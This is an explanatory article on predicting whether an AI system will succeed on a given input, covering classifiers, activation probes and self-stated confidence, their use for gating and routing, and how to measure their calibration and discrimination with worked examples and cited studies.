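# How to score predictions of whether an AI system will succeed on a given input

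## What a success predictor predicts and how its predictions are used

A success predictor estimates the probability that a particular AI system will handle a given input correctly. The system might be a language model answering an exam question, a coding agent repairing a bug, or an assistant inside a hospital's records software. Developers usually know a system's average success rate from running it on a test set, but its chance of success on a particular input may be higher or lower. Companies and researchers use success predictors to decide which inputs a system should handle and, when several systems are available, which one to use.

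### The prediction task

The outcome v is 1 if the system succeeds on an input x and 0 if it fails. A success predictor is a function a that takes x and returns a number a(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of P(v = 1 given x). *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores language models together with their success predictors, sets up the task this way.

In practice, x stands for the features of the input that the predictor receives, such as the words of a question, a numerical summary of them, or the job title of the person asking. Two predictors with different features can therefore give different probabilities for the same input without either being wrong. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Usually v records whether an answer matches an answer key, but it could also record whether an output was safe or whether the user was satisfied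 with it.

Much of the literature calls a success predictor an "assessor", a term from *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022). The paper criticizes evaluators for reducing test results to aggregate figures, which discards most of the information in them, and proposes keeping every result as training data. An assessor in this sense models the probability of a result r, given a profile π of the AI system and a description μ of the problem. Because the system's profile is an input, one assessor can in principle cover many systems; a(x) is the simpler case in which the system is fixed. The paper also proposes that every deployed AI system should have its own assessor.

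### Where the predictions come from

The most direct method is to train a classifier on the system's past results. A developer runs the system on a few thousand questions, marks each answer right or wrong, converts each question into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) and fits a model that predicts the mark from the embedding. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that any standard binary classifier will do, from a random forest to a small fine-tuned language model. The trained classifier can make predictions without running the system or having access to its internals. It does need marked results to train on, and a fair test must use inputs that were not part of the training. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) applied this rule strictly in its experiments, so an input used to train an assessor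 could not reappear in its test, even paired with a different AI system.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that predicts success from the system's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes a question and produces an answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a simple probe by recording a language model's activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. They averaged the activations over the questions the model went on to get right, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. As few as 160 questions were enough to find a useful direction. The scores rank questions but don't give the probability that the model will succeed on them.

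Some commercial systems keep their activations secret, so outsiders can't train probes on them. *LLM Router* (2026) describes how to predict the success of such a closed model from the activations of a different, open model.

The easiest way to get a success prediction is to ask the model for one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) prompted language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they could not.

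Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the three methods on the same questions for six open models, after training the classifier and the probe on general trivia. They measured the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher score, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.85 on further trivia, the probe 0.80 and stated confidence 0.50. On questions about which country a city is in, a subject the training data didn't cover, the classifier fell to 0.66 and the probe to 0.73, while stated confidence stayed at 0.50. For the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic, higher than the probe. No method scored above about 0.60 for any model on grade-school math word problems.

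So the ranking of methods depends on the model and the questions, and a good result on one model or set of questions is weak evidence about another. Results can also go out of date. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on the open model GPT-OSS-20B at several levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's score on the same pairs measure fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss. Still, some findings from models that answer at once will probably not hold for models that reason at length.

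### Before, during and after the run

All the predictions described so far are made before the system produces any output. Judging a finished output is a different task, and tools that do it are usually called verifiers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes P(correct given the question and this answer) from P(correct given the question and this model). A finished answer is already right or wrong, so an ideal verifier would return only 1 or 0. An ideal prediction made before the run can fall between 0 and 1, because language models normally draw their outputs at random. If a model gets a question right on 70% of its attempts, the ideal prediction is 0.7, which Yang and colleagues call the model's expected accuracy on that question.

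A verifier has more information than an early predictor because it can inspect the answer. But predicting success before the system answers avoids wasted runs, and a wrong answer that sounds convincing can't affect the prediction. Pacchiardi and colleagues give both reasons for excluding from their benchmark any predictor that uses the system's output, although they allow activations recorded while the system takes in the input.

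The boundary is less clear for reasoning models, which can work through a whole problem in hidden text before stating the confidence they are supposed to give in advance. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues set the hidden reasoning budget to zero in their single-step experiments.

Agents blur this distinction further, because an agent may take dozens of actions on one task and a prediction can come at any point. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent attaches a confidence from 0 to 100 to each action. The target is the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It is not whether the latest step was correct, since a long task usually has many routes to a solution and "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step.

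When a prediction is made also determines which decisions it can support. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) points out that knowing a task is hard helps an operator decide whether to attempt it and with which model. It doesn't help them decide whether to stop a run that is under way, because the task is equally hard on every attempt. For that, they need signs that the current attempt is going wrong.

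### Gating and routing

A gate accepts an input if a(x) reaches a threshold, and the system then handles it. Otherwise, the gate rejects the input or passes it on, perhaps to a person. Some gates apply the same rule to finished outputs.

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a predictor at an academic medical centre where clinicians put questions to a language model inside the electronic health record. Success means the clinician accepted the answer, so v is 1 for a "thumbs up" and 0 for a "thumbs down". The predictor makes its estimate before there is any response, using the query, the clinician's role and department, and which of two language models will respond. On four and a half months of new queries, it ranked the success above the failure in 72% of success-failure pairs. The same predictor can serve different gates if the threshold is changed.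 With a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms, so that the system could decline to answer, 88% of the flagged queries had answers that clinicians rejected. The predictor caught 99% of rejected answers, with more false alarms, when the threshold was chosen to miss as few as possible so that extra safety checks could run.

Those figures come from only 878 of the hospital's 74,729 interactions. Users clicked a rating on 1,196, and 878 of those remained after cleaning. Registered nurses clicked often and resident doctors seldom did, so the predictor could do better or worse on queries that nobody rated.

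Routing sends each input to one of several AI systems according to predicted success and price. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common rule, which sends the input to the system with the highest value of q − λc. Here q is the system's predicted probability of success on the input, c is its predicted cost, and λ is how much probability of success the operator will give up to save one unit of money. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per query, an expensive one costs 10 cents, and λ is 0.02 for each cent. On an easy question, with predictions of 0.80 for the cheap model and 0.90 for the expensive one, the values are 0.78 and 0.70, so the cheap model gets the question. On a harder question, with predictions of 0.30 and 0.75, the values are 0.28 and 0.55, so the expensive model gets it.

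Not every router contains a success predictor. Cloudflare's Auto Router, as InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes it, classifies requests by complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In the company's own benchmark, its success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. We can't tell from these two numbers whether it routes well, because even a crude mixture of a cheap model and a strong one saves money and loses some accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared six other commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a router that chose at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. None of them beat the random router, and one fell more than ten points short. Lugoloobi and colleagues got better results by routing with their probes, which matched the best single model on a set of mathematics problems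 at up to 70% lower cost, though with a pool of fairly small open models and a single kind of task.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A system's average accuracy on a set of inputs is the base rate of success, the share of inputs with v = 1. It doesn't show which inputs the system fails on. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two self-driving systems. One detects pedestrians reliably by day but often fails at night. The other fails less often overall, but at random. The first is safer despite its lower average accuracy, because its driver knows when to take over.

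A success predictor that assigns the base rate to every input would be right on average but useless for a gate, which could only accept every input or reject every input. A better predictor's advantage must come from how its predictions vary from input to input, which accuracy does not measure.

### Ten inputs

In the invented example below, a success predictor gave a probability of success for each of ten inputs before an AI system ran on them. The rows are sorted from the highest prediction to the lowest. The example is small so that readers can do every calculation by hand, and judging a real predictor would take far more inputs.

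| Input | Prediction a(x) | Outcome v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The system succeeded on six of the ten, so the base rate is 0.6.

One cannot tell from a single row whether a predicted probability is right. The system succeeded on input 5, which had a prediction of 0.70, but a failure would also have been compatible with that prediction. To check a probability, one has to collect inputs with similar predictions and see how often the system succeeded on them.

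The predictions mostly rank successes above failures, but input 4 failed with a prediction of 0.80 while input 8 succeeded with 0.40. This check depends only on the ranking, so a probe's raw scores would work as well as probabilities.

A gate with a threshold of 0.80 accepts inputs 1 to 4, and the system fails on one of them. The gate also rejects inputs 5, 6 and 8, which the system would have handled correctly. Someone who runs such a gate will want to know how often it accepts failures, and how many successes it rejects in order to avoid them.

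A predictor can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, halving every prediction in the table leaves their order unchanged but changes what the numbers mean, and the gate at 0.80 then accepts nothing.

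## Calibration, or whether stated probabilities match success rates

A success predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed success rates. When it gives 0.8 to a thousand inputs, the system should succeed on about 800 of them. Calibration matters whenever a gate or router uses a prediction as a probability. For example, the routing rule q − λc weighs the probability of success, q, against the monetary cost, c. If the predictions for the expensive model are too high, the operator will pay for that model too often.

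### From the definition to the calibration curve

A predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p that it produces,

P(v = 1 given a(x) = p) = p.

Calibration requires the system to succeed on a fraction p of the inputs that receive prediction p, but individual inputs in that group can have different success probabilities. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to each of a hundred questions, and the system always gets fifty of them right and the other fifty wrong. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, although a better predictor would have distinguished the two kinds of question.

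The calibration curve shows the actual success rate at each predicted probability p. A perfectly calibrated predictor's curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A predictor's curve runs below the diagonal wherever its predictions are too high. Few test sets contain many inputs with exactly the same prediction, so evaluators group similar predictions into bins and plot one point per bin in a chart called a reliability diagram. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at the bin's mean prediction. The bin's midpoint can mislead if most predictions in the bin lie near one end.

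### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator takes the absolute gap between mean prediction and success rate in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |mean prediction in bin k − success rate in bin k|

Here n_k is the number of inputs in bin k and n is the total. With two bins split at 0.5, the ten inputs from the previous section give the following.

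| Bin | Inputs | Mean prediction | Success rate | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 1 to 7 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| Below 0.5 | 8 to 10 | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05. (Input 7, with a prediction of exactly 0.50, could go in either bin without changing the total.)

Other bins give very different values for the same predictions. A single bin for all ten inputs gives 0.01, and one bin per input gives 0.33. Five bins of width 0.2 give 0.17 if a prediction on a boundary goes into the upper bin, and 0.13 if it goes into the lower one.

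Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because predictions that are too high can cancel predictions that are too low. In a narrow bin, the success rate comes from so few inputs that it differs from the mean prediction by chance, and these differences never cancel because ECE adds up absolute gaps. With one input per bin, the success rate can only be 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated prediction of p has an expected gap of 2p(1 − p). A perfectly calibrated predictor would therefore get an average ECE of 0.33 on the ten predictions in the table. The ECE of 0.05 from two bins isn't good evidence of calibration, since a perfectly calibrated predictor with the same ten predictions would average about 0.15.

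### Sample size and better estimators

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the problem by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. One simulated model was perfectly calibrated, with confidence scores distributed like those of a real image classifier. Its measured ECE was still large on samples of 200 with the customary 15 equal-width bins. The best number of bins increased with sample size. Bins holding equal numbers of inputs worked better than equal-width bins, because real classifiers give most inputs a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all inputs in the top bin and leave the others almost empty.

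They also measured how much data it takes to detect miscalibration when predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Many tests of AI agents use about a hundred tasks, which is too few for an ECE of 0.05 to mean much.

One remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) does. For each bin with observed success rate r, the method draws new rates from a normal distribution with mean r and variance r(1 − r)/n_k. These draws show how far noise alone inflates the gaps. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster to compute. The correction accounts for noise, but not for errors that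 cancel within a bin.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates calibration error without bins. It divides the test set into five parts, learns a correction to the predictions from four of them, and measures how much the correction improves predictions on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. There is nothing to gain if the original predictions were perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, an imperfect correction recovers only some of the error, so on average the estimate is a lower bound on the true calibration error.

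The test of the method used 176 classifiers trained on real tabular data, with outcomes redrawn from known probabilities so that each classifier's true calibration error was known. Most estimators that fit their bins or curves to the same data they score overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-validated versions. Still, ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the default method. The test sets had about 900 to 10,000 inputs, so ordinary ECE is adequate at that size if the bins are chosen well. On small sets, a quick check is to redraw the outcomes many times as though the predictions were exactly right and see how often the ECE is at least as high as the one observed.

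### The predictor that always says 0.6

A predictor that gives 0.6 to each of the ten inputs has an ECE of 0, because all its predictions fall in one bin, where the mean prediction and the success rate are both 0.6. By this measure it beats the predictor in the table, although it only repeats the base rate and doesn't distinguish between inputs.

The same trick works on real systems. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced its confidence on every image with its average accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 other images, this lowered ECE from 0.094 to 0.002. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's confidence scores more or less extreme by the same factor, lowered it only to 0.026. The classifier still chose the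 same labels, so its accuracy didn't change, and a comparison using only accuracy and ECE would have ranked the useless confidence scores first. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge found several influential papers that reported little besides accuracy and ECE.

### Overconfidence on average and at each level

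Many studies of language models report average overconfidence, which is the mean prediction minus the success rate. For the ten inputs it is 0.61 − 0.60, or 0.01. This measure needs no bins and is much easier to estimate than ECE, but it can be zero for a badly calibrated predictor. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of inputs whatever the prediction, and its predictor gives 0.9 to half of the inputs and 0.3 to the rest. The mean prediction is 0.6, so average overconfidence is zero, even though every prediction is 0.3 away from the success rate.

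ECE can never be smaller than the size of average overconfidence. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, and ECE is larger when some bins are too high and others too low. (Errors can also cancel between kinds of task, which neither number reveals.)

Both patterns appear in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three models attempted 100 hard software tasks, and at several points in each attempt a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 of the tasks. A quarter of the way through, the mean estimate for it was 0.58, and average overconfidence and ECE were both 0.31. Three quarters of the way through, the mean estimate had fallen to 0.17, ten points below the actual success rate, but the ECE was 0.21. Some of the difference between those two errors is probably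 noise, given only 100 tasks, but an average error of minus ten points clearly doesn't fully describe the estimates.

### What language models predict about themselves

Barkan and colleagues found that every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was overconfident on a set of 1,140 Python tasks, even though the prompt warned the models that failing a task later would be a very serious mistake. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

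The study measured ranking by AUROC, the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher prediction. Newer and larger models generally scored no better. Claude was again the exception, although most Claude models still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

A second experiment tested how overconfidence affects decisions. Each model received nine coding contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so that half of the contracts were winnable. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the winnable contracts would average 50 cents per contract offered.

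The models' decisions were close to rational given their own stated probabilities. They accepted contracts above a fairly consistent threshold, and the thresholds were consistent with risk aversion. They still did badly because the probabilities were too high. After each contract it accepted, a model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see its earlier results. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates and continued to earn about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling winnable contracts from the rest. This is fairly direct evidence that calibration matters for decisions separately from ranking. However, the experiment left out all tasks of medium difficulty, which probably made good and bad contracts easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

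Barkan and colleagues tested whether estimates improve once a model has started work by asking for a new one after every action on 499 longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o became substantially less so. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, published in October, put the same question to newer models working in a computer terminal. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model read only the task description and gave its probability of success five times, and the average was its prediction. It then attempted the task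 up to 32 separate times. This improves on the usual design because a prediction can be compared with a success rate for the same task instead of a single pass or fail.

| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
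| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions implied a success rate of about 80% on TBLite, but it achieved 42%. All three models gave lower predictions on the harder benchmark, but their predictions fell slightly less than their success rates. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task involving authentication over a web connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

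On TBLite, the Brier score was 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. Suvarna and colleagues take this as further evidence that the small models are worse calibrated. It is weaker evidence than the overconfidence figures, because a Brier score also depends on how well the predictions separate successes from failures and on how often the system succeeds. They don't report ECE, so their results show that the models overestimate their success rates on average, but not how the error varies between low and high predictions. With only one large model, the study also can't show that size is the cause.

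### Recalibration

If a predictor's errors are regular, its owner can correct them without retraining it. Recalibration takes a set of inputs that played no part in training, compares predictions with outcomes, and learns a function g that replaces each prediction p with g(p). Platt scaling, a common method, fits only two numbers, α and β:

logit g(p) = α × logit(p) + β, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

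With α = 1 and β = −1.5, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.25. A similar formula can turn a probe's raw scores into probabilities. Held-out sets are often small, and a function with only two parameters is less likely to overfit them.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. For yes-or-no outcomes, Platt scaling and two close relatives performed best on average. Methods that sort predictions into bins and give each bin one value often made the predictions worse overall, despite good ECE, because they remove the differences between inputs in the same bin. No method consistently improved the original predictions in the largest group of tabular experiments, but the gains on images were clear. The benchmark includes no language models, whose stated confidence is often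 so far off that there is probably more for recalibration to correct.

But g takes only the prediction as its input, so two inputs with the same prediction still have the same prediction after recalibration. If a predictor gives 0.9 both to easy questions and to impossible ones, g can only lower the 0.9 to their joint success rate. When g is an increasing function, as in Platt scaling with a positive α, the order of the inputs doesn't change either. The correction also becomes wrong if the relation between predictions and outcomes changes, which can happen with a new version of the AI system or a different kind of question.

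Kaddour and colleagues report an extreme case. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished solutions by the same model, its estimates averaged 73% against a success rate of 35%, with an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 but couldn't raise the AUROC, which was only 0.58. Because the original estimates barely separated successes from failures, the fitted function probably gave nearly every solution a prediction close to 0.35, much like the predictor that always outputs 0.6.

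Asking the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration less, with an ECE of 0.30. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad solutions. It lowered estimates more for bad solutions with Gemini 3 Pro (18 points, versus 5 for good solutions) and Claude Opus 4.5 (16 versus 8), but neither difference was statistically significant on 100 tasks. If the effect is real, the new prompt brought out information that rescaling the old estimates could not have supplied.

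Training the predictor itself can also make its predictions more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded an agent during training for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its tasks. The agent became better at recognizing early on which tasks it would fail, and its task success rate did not drop. But in the main test environment, a set of simulated household tasks, it did not become better at recognizing which of its attempts at the same task would fail.

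## Discrimination, or whether successes get higher predictions than failures

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. A predictor that gives 0.6 to every input has no discrimination, even though it can be perfectly calibrated. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher prediction.

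### From the ROC curve to counting pairs

Every threshold for a gate produces two rates. The true positive rate is the share of successes that the gate accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Some of the points for the ten inputs are:

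| Threshold | Inputs accepted | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 to 3 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 1 to 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 7 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.40 | 1 to 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 10 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The curve steps up for each success the gate admits and right for each failure. Random predictions give a diagonal line on average, with an area of 0.5 beneath it. A perfect ranking gives a curve that goes straight up and then straight across, with an area of 1 beneath it.

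Each of the four failures adds a strip a quarter of a unit wide to the area. The strip's height is the share of successes that rank above that failure: 3/6 for input 4, 5/6 for input 7, and 1 for inputs 9 and 10. The total area is therefore 0.83.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Input 4 wrongly ranks above inputs 5, 6 and 8, and input 7 wrongly ranks above input 8. The other 20 pairs are in the right order, which gives 20/24, or 0.83.

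Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. For them, the area is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The predictor that always outputs 0.6 has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Ties also matter for less extreme predictors. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911. A language model that only states its confidence as 80, 90 or 95 will lose some of its AUROC in the same way.

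### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Squaring every prediction in the table turns 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.01 but doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.83. The mean prediction falls from 0.61 to 0.44, although the system still succeeds on 60% of the inputs.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the system's accuracy. Suppose the test set contained ten copies of each failure and one of each success. Accuracy would drop from 60% to 13% (6 successes among 46 inputs), but AUROC would still be 0.83, because each failure would still rank below the same share of successes. This makes it easier to study a predictor separately from the system it describes, but a high AUROC is no reason to trust the system, even on the inputs that a gate accepts.

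Finally, AUROC treats a misordered pair near the top of the ranking just like one near the bottom. Two other rankings of six successes (S) and four failures (F) also put 20 of 24 pairs in the right order:

- S S S S S F F F F S
- S S F S S S S F F F

A gate that accepts the top five inputs accepts no failures under the upper ranking and one under the lower. If it accepts the top seven, it accepts two failures under the upper ranking and only one under the lower. The two ROC curves cross, and which predictor is better depends on how many inputs the operator needs the system to handle. (Pooling easy and hard kinds of task can also raise AUROC, even if the predictor can't rank inputs within either kind.)

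### Sampling error when failures are few

A capable system may fail on very few of the inputs in a test set, and AUROC is then much less precise than the size of the set suggests. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. With A for the AUROC, n₁ for the number of successes and n₀ for the number of failures, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

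Q₁ is the probability that two random successes both rank above one random failure, and Q₂ is the probability that one random success ranks above two random failures. When the raw predictions aren't available, Hanley and McNeil approximate these as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For a test set of 500 inputs with 490 successes, 10 failures and an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711, and the standard error is 0.053. The approximation assumes that the successes' scores are more spread out than the failures'. If the reverse is true, the standard error is 0.085. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 0.10 or 0.17 on either side of 0.80, depending on which scores are more spread out, so the predictor could be anything from mediocre to excellent.

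With 250 successes and 250 failures, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.020. Increasing the successes to 4,900 while keeping the same 10 failures only lowers the standard error from 0.053 to 0.052. This is because AUROC is the fraction of successes that outrank each failure, averaged over the failures. More successes make each fraction more precise, but there are still only ten fractions to average.

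Comparing two predictors takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 successes and 176 failures for each predictor, assuming each has a separate test set. Testing both on the same inputs and analysing the results as pairs requires fewer, because the difficult cases are then the same for both.

### Precision and recall for failures

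A gate that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures is at the same point on the ROC curve however common failures are, but the share of its rejections that are justified depends on how common they are. On 250 successes and 250 failures, it rejects 25 successes and 200 failures, so 89% of its rejections are justified. On 490 successes and 10 failures, it rejects 49 successes and 8 failures, so only 14% are justified. A person who reviews every rejected input would see mostly failures in the first case and mostly successes in the second.

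Precision and recall show the difference. Here it makes sense to treat failure, rather than the usual success, as the positive class. Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are failures (89% or 14%), and recall is the share of all failures that the gate rejects (80% in both cases). A precision-recall curve plots the two at every threshold. Average precision summarizes the curve as the mean of the precision at each failure, with inputs ranked from the lowest prediction to the highest. In the table of ten inputs, the failures rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4, or 0.83.

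This equals the AUROC to two decimal places only by coincidence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the baseline for a random ranking is the share of positives in the data. Here it is 0.4, but with 10 failures in 500 it would be 0.02, so average precision is hard to compare between systems with different failure rates. If success rather than failure were the positive class in the set of 500, the baseline would be 0.98 and even a useless predictor would look excellent. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, recommends making the rare class positive, and gives an example in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision only 0.32.

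McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule, accepted by some researchers, that precision-recall measures are better when one class is rare. They show that the area under the precision-recall curve can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. If failure is the positive class, those subgroups are the kinds of task on which the system often fails. A developer who selects success predictors by this measure might neglect occasional failures on tasks that the system usually gets right, and users may well not check its output on those tasks.

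*Resolving power* (2023) explains that if one predictor's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, that predictor has the larger area under both the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve. The two areas can rank the predictors differently only when the ROC curves cross, and the precision-recall area is then larger for the predictor that does better on the inputs it ranks as most suspicious. That is useful if reviewers can look only at the most suspicious few. But the precision-recall curve is imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only ten failures.

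### Do AI agents know which of their attempts failed?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of calibration and discrimination in recent AI agents. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and each has a single correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The paper used the 26 of the 50 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

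Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it, to remove deliberate randomness from its outputs. After each attempt, the agent reviewed its full record of the task and rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. These ratings judge finished work, as a verifier's do, so they aren't evidence of what the agent could have predicted before it started. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because they consider it the only practical one for people who use commercial models through standard interfaces.

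Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The group's results page, Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, shows how weakly the two measures are related. Four of its 15 agents are below, where ECE is one minus the page's calibration score.

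| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Best calibrated | 68.5% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Tied for highest AUROC | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The most accurate agent had the lowest AUROC of the 15. It was also far better calibrated than the least accurate agent, but this may be weak evidence of self-knowledge. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its failure rate. For the most accurate agent, that rate is 0.21, the same as its ECE in the table. So calibration can improve just because accuracy rises while confidence stays high. This can't explain the calibration of the best-calibrated agent, whose ECE would have been 0.32 if it had always reported 100% confidence.

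Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.80. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, the standard error of the lower figure is about 0.05 even if we count each GAIA task only once. But the agents failed on different tasks. A stronger model no longer makes some of the mistakes that were easy to notice, and its remaining failures may be harder for any model to recognize. So a fall in AUROC from one model to the next doesn't necessarily mean that the newer one is worse at judging the same work.

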